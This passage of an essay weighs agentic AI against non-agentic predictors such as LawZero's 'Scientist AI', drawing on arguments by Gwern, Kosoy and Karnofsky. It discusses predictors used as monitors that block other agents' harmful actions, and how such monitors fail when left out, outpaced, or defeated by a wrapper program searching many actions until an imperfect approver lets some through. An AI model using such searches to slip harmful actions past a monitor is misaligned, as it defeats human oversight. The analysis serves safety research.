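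Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. He gives a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. This is a substantial assumption, since an agent may learn about a trap only by falling into it.

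Many of the choices Gwern lists happen inside a computation or during training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine. A system can make these choices to improve its accuracy without having a large-scale goal. His economic argument is harder to answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) suggests using the predictor to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. The predictor wouldn't have to outperform the agents, and it would be much faster than a human supervisor. But a company racing its competitors could leave out the monitor, and critics of Scientist AI worry that matching the leading systems costs so much that Scientist AI may arrive too late.

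Kosoy objects that harmless AI doesn't solve the problem even if it works. She told Petillo that anyone can write a harmless program, because a program that does nothing is harmless. The danger is that somebody will build a powerful AI with the wrong goals, and she thinks defending against it will take systems that can make better models and longer plans than humans can. She studies agents because she expects both the threat and the defence to be agents.

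A monitoring system could stop an agent only if the agent's developers had installed it. If they had refused, people could still use a predictor to anticipate what the agent would do and prepare for it. That might be enough against a slow threat, such as an agent that gradually accumulates money, but it seems much less likely to work against an agent that acts faster than people can read the predictor's warnings.

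### Predictors in the wrong program

A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. The code lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve an outcome, carries out the most promising, and repeats. The predictor remains as honest as before, but the whole system now pursues a goal. The code supplies both that goal and the *affordances*, or available actions, which LawZero counts as one of three pillars of agency. A certificate that the predictor has no goals would therefore not establish whether the system containing it has any.

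Scientist AI at least puts the goal where people can read it. Karnofsky's distinction between calculating an action and executing it applies here because separate programs handle the two steps. The combination can still be unsafe. If the predictor wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, and the surrounding program considers 100,000 harmful actions while searching for a way to reach its goal, about ten will be approved. The program may then carry out whichever looks most effective. Bengio and colleagues exclude such agents from their theorem and leave safety cases for them to future work.

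A tool can also serve someone else's bad goal. Gwern's example of a tool is a system that predicts which chemicals would make useful drugs. A similar system that predicts which chemicals are poisonous could help a company avoid them or help a poisoner choose one, and greater accuracy makes that misuse more dangerous. The program around Scientist AI could refuse the poisoner's request, but anyone who obtained the predictor could write a program without that safeguard.

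Tools can cause harm that nobody intends. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less carefully as they come to trust it, and to lose the skill to check them. He also uses Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. If thousands of drivers each follow its directions along the route that looks fastest, traffic in the area can get worse for everyone.
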